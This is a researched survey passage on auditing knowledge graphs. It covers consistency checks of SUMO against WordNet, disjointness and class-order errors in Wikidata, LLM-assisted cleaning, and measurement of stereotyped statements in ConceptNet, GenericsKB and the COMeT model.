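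- **Opposites.** WordNet lists "frozen" and "liquescent" as opposites, and the mapping links them to freezing and melting in SUMO. The expected conclusion is that nothing is both a freezing and a melting.
- **Roles.** WordNet records that the result of scheduling is a schedule. In SUMO's terms, some act of planning should result in a plan.
- **Mapping.** WordNet records that some nouns and verbs refer to the same event, such as "affirmation" and "affirm". The mapping should link them to compatible classes.

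For each question, Álvez and colleagues used four versions of the prover Vampire and one of E to try to derive both the expected conclusion and its opposite from Adimen-SUMO, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. If a prover derives the expected conclusion, the question counts as proved. If it derives the opposite, the question counts as refuted, and there is a mistake in SUMO, WordNet or the mapping between them. Otherwise the question remains undecided.

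| Kind of question | Total | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 3,004 | 1,444 | 31 | 1,529 |
| Roles | 1,965 | 222 | 28 | 1,715 |
| Mapping | 2,536 | 717 | 788 | 1,031 |
| All | 7,505 | 2,383 | 847 | 4,275 |

The 4,969 questions about opposites and roles test SUMO's knowledge. The provers proved 34% of them, refuted 1% and left 65% undecided. SUMO covers opposites better than roles, as the provers proved 48% of the questions about opposites but only 11% of those about roles.

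The questions exposed far more errors in the mapping. For instance, the mapping links one sense of "represent" to stating and a related sense of "representation" to imagining. SUMO classes stating as an intentional process and dreaming as a kind of imagining, and it makes dreaming disjoint from intentional processes, so the two words can't refer to the same event. In the 2015 study, a question based on the opposites "whisper" and "shout" had also exposed a bad link. The mapping equated whispering with speaking and shouting with vocalizing, although something can be both.

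The questions can also measure progress. Of the 4,969 knowledge questions, Álvez and colleagues proved 170 using an older translation of SUMO, 325 using an early version of Adimen-SUMO and 1,117 using the 2017 version, all with the same version of Vampire.

### Errors in the questions themselves

To explain the results, Álvez and colleagues checked a random sample of 75 questions by hand. In 32 of them (43%, Wilson interval 32% to 54%), the mapping linked at least one word to the wrong SUMO concept. Most of these errors involved adjectives. For example, the mapping links "homemade", which describes a property, to the process of making something.

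A badly formed question can still pass. In the sample, the provers proved 19 knowledge questions, nine of which had a faulty mapping. A likely reason is that most pairs of classes in SUMO are disjoint, so a prover can often show that two classes have no members in common even if the mapping picked the wrong classes. The overall pass rate of 34% therefore overstates how much of WordNet's knowledge SUMO contains.

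Álvez and colleagues found no false axiom in the 33 sampled proofs, which included proofs of refutations. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the Wilson interval for the share of proofs that use a false axiom runs from 0 to 10%.

Of the 43 questions with a correct mapping, 25 were undecided. For three of these, the answer followed from SUMO, but the provers ran out of time or memory. The other 22 were undecided mainly because SUMO lacked the necessary knowledge. One undecided question led Álvez and colleagues to notice that no axiom made birth and death disjoint. *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO* (Álvez, 2019) reports similar problems, including mapping errors and missing knowledge, in a sample from a larger set of questions.

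### Filling the gaps by assumption

In a 2020 study, Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau directly measured one kind of missing knowledge in Adimen-SUMO. For almost 30% of the pairs of classes, they could not establish whether the two were disjoint or one was a subclass of the other. The ontology leaves open, for example, whether a sandwich can be an agent able to reason.

They tried two ways to fill these gaps automatically, treating all the unsettled pairs as disjoint in one version of the ontology and as overlapping in the other. They tested both versions and the original on 14,324 questions from WordNet, which took almost 300 days of processor time. Vampire could decide 51% of the questions with the original ontology, 68% with the disjoint version and 66% with the overlapping version.

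Álvez and colleagues describe this as a large improvement in competence, but they count a question as solved whether the prover proves it or refutes it. Among the questions that the original left undecided, assuming disjointness led to 412 proofs and 2,724 refutations, while assuming overlap led to 2,684 proofs and 133 refutations. The answer often depended on the assumption. For example, "Drinking water is a beverage" was false if the unsettled classes were disjoint and true if they overlapped.

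Cyc assumes that kinds of living thing are disjoint unless its hierarchy relates them. This makes contradictions easier to find, but it depends on a complete hierarchy. Álvez and colleagues suggest using WordNet to decide whether to assume that each pair of classes is disjoint, so that melting and freezing become disjoint but water and beverages don't. This seems sensible, but auditors would then need test questions from another source, because the ontology would agree with WordNet by design.

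### What the questions don't cover

A set of questions tests only the axioms that the provers use to answer them. Although the 2017 study had 7,505 questions, its proofs used just 2,149 of the 7,437 axioms in Adimen-SUMO, or 29%. Any of the other 5,288 could have been false without affecting the proofs. An auditor can reduce this problem by listing the unused axioms and writing questions about those with the greatest reach.

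Hand-written questions remain useful even in small numbers. SUMO's developers have kept a set of about 50 since 2007. It has helped them find contradictions, and it shows when a change to one axiom removes a conclusion that should still follow.

Generated questions also depend on the knowledge and opinions of the people who wrote the source. If WordNet and SUMO contain the same mistake, the question won't expose it. The slanted assertion "lawyers are dishonest" will also go undetected unless an auditor already suspects that the graph contains the stereotype and tests for it, for example by adding "Carla is dishonest" to the list of statements that a prover should not be able to derive from her profession.

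## Tracing wrong class links in Wikidata

Wikidata has no built-in software that searches for contradictions, but auditors can search for them with its disjointness statements and query language. In the summer of 2024, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, 2024) narrowed about ten million violations down to 14,480 cases worth examining and traced most of those to a single link above the class "gene".

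### From ten million violations to 14,480 culprits

Wikidata's editors state that classes are disjoint by recording that a larger class is their "disjoint union". For example, they divided "vehicle" into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft. A union of n classes implies n(n − 1)/2 disjoint pairs, so this one implies six. In August 2024, Wikidata had 758 such statements, which implied 7,027 pairs. Most of the statements are about very specific classes such as "first Monday of the month", but a few are about classes near the top of the hierarchy and so affect far more classes. The pair "abstract entity" and "concrete object" separates 1.3 million classes from 2.8 million others, or about 3.7 trillion pairs.

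Wikidata doesn't enforce disjointness, so an editor can put a class under both members of a disjoint pair. Doğan and Patel-Schneider wrote a program that looked for such classes (subclass violations) and for items that are instances of both members (instance violations). Only 51 of the 7,027 pairs had subclass violations, but the program found 86,042 subclass violations and 9,951,333 instance violations in total. An item counts once for every pair it violates, so the number of distinct items is smaller.

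Most of these violations are consequences of others. If a class is under both members of a pair, so are all its subclasses. The auditor therefore needs only the most general class in each such group, the culprit class. For two disjoint classes X and Y, a class C is a culprit if

- C is a subclass of both X and Y, and
- no direct superclass of C is a subclass of both X and Y.

If an editor adds "every lawyer is a profession" to the small graph of twelve statements, "lawyer" falls under both "person" and "profession". It is a culprit because neither of its direct superclasses, "professional" and "profession", is itself under both. A subclass "tax lawyer" would also be a violation, but not a culprit, because its superclass "lawyer" is already a violation. In Wikidata, "bow" was a culprit because it was under both "gun" and "draft weapon". Correcting it would very likely also correct its 26 subclasses.

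The program found 14,480 culprits, 13,520 of them for the pair "abstract entity" and "concrete object". The average was about six subclass violations and 687 instance violations per culprit, though the numbers varied widely. A small community of editors could check a list of this length by hand.

### The link above "gene"

About three quarters of the culprits (10,753) were subclasses of "gene". Each was under "abstract entity" through "gene" and under "concrete object" through another route. Doğan and Patel-Schneider concluded that genes are physical, so the mistake was the link that put "gene" under an abstract class.

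The contradiction appears only in subclasses of "gene" that also have superclasses under "concrete object". "Gene" was never under "concrete object", so it isn't a culprit. One wrong link produced over 10,000 culprits, and an editor who took them one at a time could have spent months changing classes that were fine. When many similar classes are culprits, it makes sense to check their shared superclasses first.

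Doğan and Patel-Schneider expected that removing the link would clear all of these culprits, but they hadn't removed it at the time of writing because doing so would have interfered with the rest of their investigation. No published follow-up describes anyone removing it since. *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2025), which draws on new queries run in July 2025, mentions that the abstract and concrete classes still overlap in places, but not what happened to "gene".

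They had tried a similar repair on "biological sequence", which caused around 50,000 subclass violations. Its superclasses classified it as both a physical molecule and an arrangement of chemical units. An established biology ontology classifies the equivalent concept as data, so they kept the abstract superclass, removed the physical one and cited the ontology to prevent objections from other editors. The total of 86,042 is what remained after this repair.

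Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore decided that biological sequences are abstract and genes are physical. Both decisions are defensible, but neither follows from the contradiction, which shows only that the class links can't all be right. The *Class* entry for genes in BioPAX, an ontology for data on biological pathways, instead treats a gene as an abstract schema and the DNA as its physical encoding. Doğan and Patel-Schneider also point out that Wikidata used "gene" for both the sequence and the molecule, which should be separate items.

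They also calculate that Wikidata had at most 3,728 mistakes of this kind, one for "gene" and one for each of the 3,727 other culprits. This limit is too low, because a culprit that falls under the wrong class by two separate routes needs two repairs. A mistake in one of a culprit's subclasses can also go uncounted, because the subclass becomes a culprit only after an editor corrects the first mistake.

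### What was wrong with the other culprits

Some of the other wrong links were simple mistakes. "Linguistic rights activist" was a subclass of "social movement", which implies that each activist is a movement. Other links came from ambiguous names. "Food waste" can mean either discarded food or the act of wasting it, and editors had given it superclasses for both.

"Artificial lake" was a subclass of "lake", which was a subclass of "natural object", so every reservoir was classed as both natural and artificial. Cyc could treat "lakes are natural" as default-true and record reservoirs as an exception. A subclass link in Wikidata allows no exceptions, so an editor has to move the "natural object" link from "lake" to a new class for natural lakes, or decide that reservoirs aren't lakes.

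Sometimes the disjointness statement itself is wrong. The division of "vehicle" makes aircraft and watercraft disjoint, but a seaplane is both. Removing one of the seaplane's superclasses would resolve the contradiction but delete a correct link. The disjointness statements that affect the most classes are also not well established. In 2025, the top class, "entity", had seven such divisions. Editors had already deprecated three, and none of the seven cited a source.

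The check also misses some classes. In July 2025, 28,648 classes had no chain of subclass links up to "entity", so the disjointness statements near the top of the hierarchy couldn't expose any mistakes in them.

### Subclass or instance?

Researchers sort classes by order to detect links that confuse "subclass of" with "instance of". A first-order class, such as "lawyer", has individuals as its instances. A second-order class, such as "profession", has first-order classes as its instances, and so on. An instance link should go up one order, and a subclass link should stay within the same order. Making "lawyer" a subclass of "profession" would imply that every lawyer is a profession. The link breaks the subclass rule because it joins a first-order class to a second-order one.

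Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Type or Individual?*, found that "mayor" in Wikidata was both an instance of "position" and, through "public office", a subclass of it. Frank Hilker was an instance of "mayor", so these links wrongly implied that he was a position.

A study of a September 2020 copy of Wikidata found 2,035,434 cases of an item that was both an instance and a subclass of the same class. A study from early 2016 had found 15,177, according to Patel-Schneider and Doğan, so the number had grown 134-fold in under five years. A related pattern, in which a class is a subclass of two others and one of those is an instance of the other, grew from 441 cases to over three million. For example, "Turkey red" was a subclass of both "red" and "color", while "red" was an instance of "color".

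"Gene" and "protein" account for 85% of the two million cases, and many of those came from bulk imports of biological databases that didn't distinguish classes from individuals. One bad decision in an import script can produce hundreds of thousands of wrong links, so the 134-fold growth doesn't mean that editors became that much more careless. Outside biology, the numbers were much smaller and changed slowly. For example, 6,795 cases involved "language" in 2020, and Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues counted 7,062 in May 2023 in *Evidence of Large-Scale Conceptual Disarray in Multi-Level Taxonomies in Wikidata*.

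Editors do correct many of these mistakes. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata, going back to 2014. Editors had removed 935,000 subclass links and replaced 444,000 of them with an instance link alone. For example, Chemical Markup Language had been a subclass of "markup language" and became an instance of it. Only about 44,000 replacements changed an instance link to a subclass link.

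Dadalto and colleagues explain the gene cases differently from Doğan and Patel-Schneider. They consider TP53, a human gene that was both an instance of "gene" and a subclass of "protein-coding gene", which is itself a subclass of "gene". They treat TP53 as a class of physical things, because our cells contain many copies of it, and "gene" as a class of such classes, much like "profession". They therefore suggest replacing TP53's subclass link to "protein-coding gene" with an instance link.

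On this view, the link from "gene" up to the abstract classes may be correct, because a class is abstract even if its members are molecules. The mistakes would be the many subclass links below "gene". Deleting either the one link above "gene" or the many links below it would remove the contradictions, so a clean result wouldn't show which links were wrong.

### Breaking the instance loops

Another sign of confusion is an instance loop, a chain of links that makes an item an instance of itself. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items in such loops in June 2024. Seven were very general classes that are correctly instances of themselves, such as "entity", which is an entity. The other 113 were mistakes, including a person, Fabio Valentini, who was listed as an instance of himself.

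A loop like this affects every class above it. If Valentini is an instance of himself, the class "human" has an instance that has an instance, and so on without end, so "human" can't have an order. The 113 wrong loops affected 1,171 classes this way.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan broke all 113 loops on 19 July 2024. For 86 of them, removing one link was enough. A first check showed that this had roughly halved the number of classes with implausibly long chains of instances below them. Some of the remaining chains came from loops the first search had missed, such as the one between "legal abuse" and "abuse of rights", which were instances of each other.

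Others involved no loop. "Bennifer", the nickname for a celebrity couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez. In all, 591 items were instances of particular humans, and 538 of these errors had the same cause, because an item called "Ogham Person Concept" was wrongly an instance of "human". After further corrections, they counted again:

| Order the class would need to have | Classes in June 2024 | Classes in August 2024 |
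|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 2,854 | 2,430 |
| At least 5 | 1,657 | 1,065 |
| At least 6 | 1,413 | 722 |

Hardly any class in Wikidata should be of fourth order or higher, so nearly all the remaining classes at those orders probably have an error somewhere below them. But a few hundred edits removed about half of the most extreme cases.

### A repair that seemed to make things worse

Another repair in the same study was less successful. Of 3,238 classes that Wikidata's links made third-order, 3,159 were also second-order, which is impossible for any class that has instances. Many were chemistry classes under "group or class of chemical entities", and that class had a second-order superclass. Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed the superclass on 23 July. They could reasonably hope this would resolve most of the conflicts, because the class had more than 3,000 subclasses.

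When they repeated the query in August, the number of conflicts had risen to 3,446.

The main reason is that many of the classes had more than one route to the same conflict (several justifications, in the terms used for the small graph), and the repair removed only one. "Protein family", for example, was directly second-order and also third-order through "group or class of proteins". Removing a superclass elsewhere in chemistry didn't affect this, so "protein family" and its subclasses stayed in conflict.

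The total number of third-order classes had also risen, from 3,238 to 3,565, so the share in conflict fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.7%. The second count also reflects other editors' changes in the meantime, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the repair.

The removal may still have been correct, but the result is a reason for caution about the untested prediction that one removal will clear over 10,000 culprits for "gene".

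### Constraints on properties

Wikidata's editors also write constraints for individual properties. A type constraint, for example, requires any item with a certain property to belong to one of a list of classes. An item can belong to a class through subclass links, so a wrong link can make a bad statement pass the check, and a missing link can make a good one fail.

Shenoy and colleagues checked five kinds of constraint on data from around the end of 2020. They found that 0.08% of statements violated mandatory type constraints, compared with 0.76% for normal ones and 20% for those that editors had marked as suggestions. Because most statements fall under normal constraints, the 0.76% amounted to 3.6 million violations.

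Some of the constraints were themselves wrong. The property "towards" was meant to record which way a service runs from a transport stop. All 64 statements that used it violated its type constraint, and in 28 of them editors had used it for the direction of blood flow in veins. Shenoy and colleagues sensibly suggest extending the constraint to veins instead of correcting the statements one by one.

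Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) report in *WiCleanData* that Wikidata still had about six million type violations in May 2026, and that many of the violating statements are true. One such true statement lists *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, an animal actor. It violates the constraint because Max is an instance of "individual animal", which wasn't an allowed class.

A violation is still a good reason to look at a statement. Among deleted statements that fell under a mandatory type constraint, 33% had violated it, compared with 0.08% of those still in Wikidata. This doesn't show that the violations led to the deletions.

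Peng and colleagues cite research showing that editors mostly resolve type violations by deleting the constraint or adding to the class hierarchy. This is the right response if the constraint is too narrow or a link is missing. But adding a false class link also removes the violation, so editors who aim only to reduce violations could make the hierarchy worse.

### Why a 40% flag rate isn't an error rate

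Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, report much worse figures. They defined a strict pattern for correct class links and tested it on 500 random items from each of six subject areas. The pattern flagged at least 40% of the items in most areas, and between 80% and nearly 100% in areas such as genetics and geography.

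The strict pattern flags some correct links as errors, so these figures don't mean that 40% of Wikidata's class links are wrong. The pattern allows a class to be an instance only of purely technical classes, but many correct classes are instances of other classes. For example, "terrestrial planet" is a subclass of "astronomical object" and an instance of "astronomical object type". Dadalto and colleagues use it as an example of correct modelling, but the strict pattern would flag it. The pattern also treats surplus links as errors even when they are true.

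The test also checks the whole structure of links around an item, so one bad link high up can make it flag thousands of items below. Because Zhao and Takeda chose the six areas, the samples don't represent Wikidata as a whole.

Only about 9% of Wikidata's items belong to classes that meet Zhao and Takeda's strictest definition, but they warn against concluding that only these items are reliable. They prefer to give each item a risk score based on how many parent classes it has (both its superclasses and the classes it is an instance of), how far apart those classes are in the hierarchy, and how much they differ in depth. Editors can look up the scores in a web tool.

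For checking millions of items, they use a quicker score based on text. A language model turns the label and description of an item and of each parent class into lists of numbers. If s is the similarity between the item's list and the average of its n parents' lists, the score is

(1 − s) × ln(n + 1)

and the software flags anything at 0.60 or above. An enzyme whose three parent classes all describe its chemistry scored 0.196. Nishi-Wakamatsu Station in Japan scored 1.482, because its ten parent classes included both "railway station" and "human settlement".

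The second factor makes the score much stricter for items with many parents. The software flags an item with two parents when the first factor reaches 0.55, but an item with ten parents when it reaches only 0.25. The software could therefore easily flag an item with many accurate parents. Zhao and Takeda leave a systematic check of the flags against human judgments to future work, so the scores are useful for deciding what to look at first but don't measure how many links are wrong.

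### Cleaning a copy of Wikidata

Peng and colleagues took a more radical approach and built a cleaned copy of Wikidata automatically. In the original, a chain of subclass links led from "film" to "condition". It went through "video work", which was a subclass of "video recording", and Wikidata describes the latter as a technique. To find such links, they asked three open language models two questions about every link from a class A to a class B:

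| Is every A a B? | Is every B an A? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Keeps the link |
| Yes | Yes | Merges the two classes |
| No | Yes | Removes the link, or merges the classes if removal would cut a class off |
| No | No | Removes the link, unless this would cut off more than three classes |

The models' majority vote rejected the link from "video work" to "video recording", which also removed the path from "film" to "condition". The software then simplified the type constraints to fit the new hierarchy and left out the statements that still violated them.

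The result has 35,000 classes instead of 4.2 million, partly because 93% of the original classes had no instances. Peng and colleagues first excluded scholarly articles and some other material, and the result keeps about 93% of the remaining statements. It has no type violations because the software deleted every statement that would have caused one. Some of the deleted statements may be true, and some false statements will have remained.

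Peng and colleagues tested the copy on tasks such as classifying items and comparing documents. It did about as well as the original on most tasks and better on some, although the results for grouping similar items were mixed. They don't report how many of the removed links were wrong, which an auditor would most want to know.

Checking links one at a time also misses mistakes that only show up over a longer chain. In the cleaned copy, "book" is reasonably a subclass of "communications media", but further links still put it under "state". An auditor can look for such cases by sampling pairs of classes several links apart and asking people whether the first is a kind of the second.

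### Warnings for editors

A cleaned copy doesn't prevent new mistakes in Wikidata itself. In 2024, Wikidata's standard editing page didn't warn editors who were about to put a class under two disjoint classes, unless they had installed a plug-in. The official query service was too slow to produce reports of such violations, so researchers had to use a faster one running on a weekly copy. Patel-Schneider and Doğan attribute the lack of warnings partly to hostility within the community towards anything that makes editing harder.

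A warning could help prevent errors like the one in Wikidata's entry for Guarani, a South American language. Editors originally entered it correctly as an instance of "language". Later, somebody made it a subclass of "indigenous language of the Americas", which is indirectly a subclass of "language", so Guarani became both an instance and a subclass of the same class. The new link probably looked harmless to someone who didn't check which higher classes it led to.

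Dadalto and colleagues built a web tool that catches this before the edit. For instance, if a user proposes making the Pulitzer Prize a subclass of "science award", the tool reports that the prize is already an instance of that class. But editors have to consult the tool themselves. *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology* (Patel-Schneider, 2025), a talk given in October 2025, still listed warnings at the time of editing among Wikidata's needs.

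No published trial seems to have measured how many mistakes such warnings would prevent. The warnings would also have to apply to bots, since people using an editing page didn't create most of the two million cases from 2020.

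## Detecting slanted assertions

Software can catch some wrong class links because they produce contradictions, but a slanted assertion can stay in a graph for years without producing one. "Lawyers are dishonest" contradicts nothing in the small graph, and an honest lawyer only counts as an exception. Only an opposing generalisation such as "lawyers are honest" would conflict with it, and editors rarely write those. People tend to mention what strikes them as unusual, a habit known as reporting bias, so they record the lawyer who stole from a client and not the thousands who didn't.

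Auditors therefore have to look for slant directly, for example by classifying the tone of statements or comparing the graph with outside figures.

### From some lawyers to every lawyer

The encyclopedia entry *Generic Generalizations* points out that "ravens are black" doesn't specify how many ravens are black. Generics such as "lawyers are dishonest" leave the number open too. People also accept "a duck lays eggs", although no male duck does.

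A generic statement can be true in English and still be a bad default, because an inheritance rule applies it to every member of a class unless an editor has recorded an exception. If "ducks lay eggs" is default-true and no editor has excluded males, the software concludes that every drake in the graph lays eggs. If a graph lists 10,000 lawyers, of whom 200 are dishonest, the default "lawyers are dishonest" produces 10,000 conclusions, and 9,800 of them are false.

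The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has argued that generics have a special connection with prejudice. On her account, they express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which is especially quick when something is dangerous. Our ancestors needed to avoid tigers without first learning what percentage of them ate people. Leslie thinks the same habit leads people to judge a whole social group by a few members' shocking acts. Other researchers in this tradition add that people accept a generic when a modest share of the group fits it, but expect a much larger share to fit when they hear it from someone else.

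Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review the evidence in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* and find it weaker than many philosophers assume. In one experiment, 70% to 77% of people accepted generics such as "sharks attack bathers". But a later study found that a striking property made people readier to accept generics about animals and artefacts, but not about groups of people. In another, participants learned either that an invented creature, the glippet, loves to play with toys or that it loves to play with fire. They were *less* willing to assume that a new glippet loved fire, and exceptions discouraged them more quickly. In a further study, people generalised from "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" about as much as from "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Saul (2023) also argues, in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, that there is not yet good reason to single generics out.

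These objections are convincing about people, but not about a graph with inheritance. The glippet experiment suggests that people discount a striking claim when they apply it to a new individual, whereas an inheritance rule applies it in full. Leslie and others have suggested that people should avoid generics about social groups. That advice may be unnecessary in conversation, but it is sound in a graph with inheritance, because "some lawyers are dishonest" supports no conclusion about Carla.

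An auditor can use this difference as a test. For each default-true assertion about a group of people, the editor has to estimate roughly what share of the group it fits and give evidence for the estimate. "Nurses have medical training" passes easily. "Lawyers are dishonest" would have to be removed or rewritten as a statement about what people believe, because nobody has good figures for the share of lawyers who are dishonest.

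### Slant in statements, coverage and classes

Rewording an assertion won't remove slant that comes from the choice of what to record. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, distinguish bias in a graph's data from bias in its schema, the classes and relations that the data has to fit. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, surveyed 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs and found examples of both.

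A statement can be slanted without being an insult. One of the surveyed studies asked crowdworkers whether Catalonia is part of Spain and got widely differing answers. A graph that records only one of those answers favors one side but is still consistent. Gianluca Demartini, who wrote the study, suggests asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds, so that an auditor can see where a disputed answer came from.

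Slanted coverage is easier to see on a map. Janowicz and colleagues plotted more than a million places and other things with a location from DBpedia against population density. The two matched well in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but large parts of Asia, Africa and South America had far fewer entries than their population would suggest. Using a version of DBpedia in another language made little difference. An accuracy audit wouldn't reveal these gaps, because every existing entry could be correct.

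The builders' choice of which distinctions to make can slant a class scheme. Janowicz and colleagues observe that many vocabularies for points of interest have dozens or even hundreds of classes for restaurants, bars and music venues but only a handful for natural features such as rivers. This is harmless in a restaurant guide, but such choices matter more when the builders must decide whether to class a person who took part in an uprising as a "protester" or a "terrorist", an example that Kraft and Usbeck take from work on bias in ontologies.

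A logical check can be slanted if it relies on a rule about how many spouses a person can have. If the schema allows one spouse at a time, the software will flag a true statement about a polygamous marriage as an error, and an editor who trusts the warning will delete it.

An auditor can find missing classes by trying to record real cases. Geller and Kollapally did this with medical terminology. They found gaps that led to under-reporting of race-specific incidents, and used outside terminologies to suggest how to fill them.

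Comparing two graphs is less reliable, because they may use the same class name for different things. The place database GeoNames is meant to include every existing theatre, DBpedia covers those of cultural or historical interest, and a Getty thesaurus includes those that matter for works of art. The geographic distribution of theatres therefore differs greatly among the three, though all of them may be correct.

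### Measuring praise and prejudice

Mehrabi and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of slanted statements so far. They took 321 names of social groups from an existing test of stereotypes and added a few that were missing, such as "Armenian", to make 329. They then collected every triple in ConceptNet that contained one of these names, along with about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB.

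They turned each triple into a simple sentence and ran two classifiers on it. One uses fixed rules to rate sentiment, or general tone. The other, a small language model, rates regard, or whether the sentence makes the group look good or bad. Before classification, they hid the group's name so that the classifiers' biases about, say, Muslims wouldn't affect the result.

For each group t, they calculated the percentage of statements with a negative label:

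O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t)

They call this overgeneralisation because a statement such as "lawyers are dishonest" attributes a bad quality to the whole group. O⁺(t) is the same measure for positive labels, since "British people are brilliant" also overgeneralises.

Their measure of disparity is the variance of these percentages across groups:

D = average over all groups of (O(t) − average O)²

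If 2%, 4% and 12% of the statements about three groups are negative, the average is 6% and the variance is (16 + 4 + 36)/3, or about 19. The square root, 4.3 percentage points, is the typical distance from the average. They also calculated the variance of the number of statements per group, which measures uneven coverage.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
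| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Typical distance from the average share with negative regard | 3 points | 15 points |
| Typical distance from the average number of statements | 376 | 488 |

(The last two rows are square roots of the published variances.)

The first two rows combine praise and prejudice and cover only statements that name one of the 329 groups, so they don't mean that 4.5% of ConceptNet is prejudiced. Much of the gap between the two resources may arise because GenericsKB has full sentences from the web, which have more room for a loaded word than ConceptNet's short triples.

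The share of statements with negative regard varied widely between groups, reaching 17% in ConceptNet and 100% in GenericsKB. "Muslim" had a high share of negative statements and "teacher" a high share of positive ones, while "British" had many of both. Some of the extremes may be due to small samples, because the measure doesn't adjust for the number of statements about a group. A group with only two sentences in GenericsKB scores 100% if both are negative.

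Coverage was also very uneven. ConceptNet averages roughly 300 statements per group, but the typical distance from that average is 376, which means that a few groups have thousands of statements while many have hardly any. GenericsKB averages only about 90 sentences per group.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

To test the classifiers, Mehrabi and colleagues had crowdworkers label 3,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 1,500 from GenericsKB as favourable, prejudiced or neutral. The sentiment classifier matched the crowdworkers' labels 83% of the time on ConceptNet and 70% on GenericsKB. The regard classifier matched them 75% of the time on ConceptNet and 61% on GenericsKB.

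This sounds respectable, but most of the ConceptNet statements were neutral. The published error rates imply that a program which called every statement neutral would have agreed with people on between 73% and 83% of them. The results for prejudice alone are more informative:

| | Share of prejudiced statements found | Share of "prejudiced" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, regard | 70% | 34% |
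| ConceptNet, sentiment | 26% | 53% |
| GenericsKB, regard | 81% | 33% |
| GenericsKB, sentiment | 43% | 54% |

People disagreed with two out of three of the regard classifier's "prejudiced" labels. On the labelled ConceptNet statements, the regard classifier applied the label about twice as often as people did, and the sentiment classifier about half as often. A list of loaded words did even worse, finding only about a tenth of the prejudiced statements in ConceptNet.

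The labelled statements were probably not typical, so these error rates can't reliably correct the 3.4% and 4.5%. The error rates imply that the regard classifier flagged more than a fifth of the labelled statements, compared with 3.4% of all the ConceptNet statements in the study. The labellers also often disagreed, with agreement scores of 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

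The classifiers are still useful for finding statements that people should check. Reading three flagged statements to find a prejudiced one is much quicker than reading 100,000. Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes than these classifiers from 2014 and 2019, but they may share the prejudices they are supposed to detect.

Better classifiers wouldn't solve every problem, because tone isn't the same as slant. "Nurses are women" is a stereotype with a neutral tone, while "prisoners have lost their freedom" sounds negative but is true. The lawyer triple is harder to judge. Its relation is only "related to", so it may well be accurate as a record of the words people associate with lawyers. It becomes a prejudice when a program or a reader takes it as a fact about lawyers.

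The percentages also ignore reach, so in a graph with inheritance, an auditor should read the flagged assertions with the greatest reach first.

### What COMeT learned from ConceptNet

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested COMeT, a language model that proposes new triples for ConceptNet. Its developers started with GPT, a 2018 model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on ConceptNet's triples. For each of the 329 groups, Mehrabi and colleagues had COMeT complete all 34 relations it had learned and kept the ten best answers to each, which produced about 112,000 statements. These statements included (mexican, causes, poverty) and (muslim, causes, terrorism). On average, about 25% of the statements about religious groups had negative regard.

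They then tried to reduce the problem by filtering the training data. They ran both classifiers on ConceptNet's triples, kept only the neutral ones and trained COMeT again. Crowdworkers judged 3,000 statements, some from each version of COMeT.

| | Original COMeT | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Neutral, according to the sentiment classifier | 62.6% | 63.2% |
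| Neutral, according to the regard classifier | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Quality, according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

People rated more of the filtered model's statements as neutral, but they also rated its triples as less valid. Some loss of quality is unsurprising because a filter for tone also removes useful commonsense knowledge, such as the positive statement "People love their children." Mehrabi and colleagues didn't compare the filter with removing the same number of triples at random, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from having less training data.

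Removing the flagged triples reduced COMeT's praise and prejudice only slightly, which suggests that those triples were not the only cause. Human raters judged 44.2% of its statements non-neutral before the removal and 39.5% after, a relative drop of about a tenth. The classifiers found almost no change.

GPT's earlier training on text may well explain the rest. The sentiment classifier labeled COMeT's statements about these groups non-neutral about eight times as often as ConceptNet's. A model trained on a lot of text about Muslims and terrorism can associate the two without ConceptNet.

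But there are other explanations. The filter missed some prejudiced triples, since neither classifier found all of them. The questions also differed from the contents of ConceptNet, because COMeT had to generate something that every group "causes", even if ConceptNet had nothing on the subject, and it is hard to finish "Mexicans cause" with anything neutral.

Some evidence also suggests that the graph itself contributes to bias. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, describe an experiment in which Melotte and colleagues trained three language models on two commonsense graphs, ConceptNet and one drawn from Wikidata. Bias increased with the size of the graph, although the two graphs differ in more than size. One model trained on ConceptNet produced descriptions of Afghans and Indians, among others, that were more negative than average.

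Researchers could separate the two sources by having the original GPT complete the same sentences and by training an identical network from scratch on ConceptNet alone. Mehrabi and colleagues did neither, so their results show that COMeT is biased and that most of the bias survives this filter, but not how much of it ConceptNet caused.

### Whose common sense is in Cyc?

A tone classifier would be unlikely to flag "people smile when something makes them happy". But how readily people smile probably differs between cultures, and Cyc's builders had to choose a default. Copeland describes their goal as capturing the common sense, or "consensus reality", of a 20th-century Westerner.

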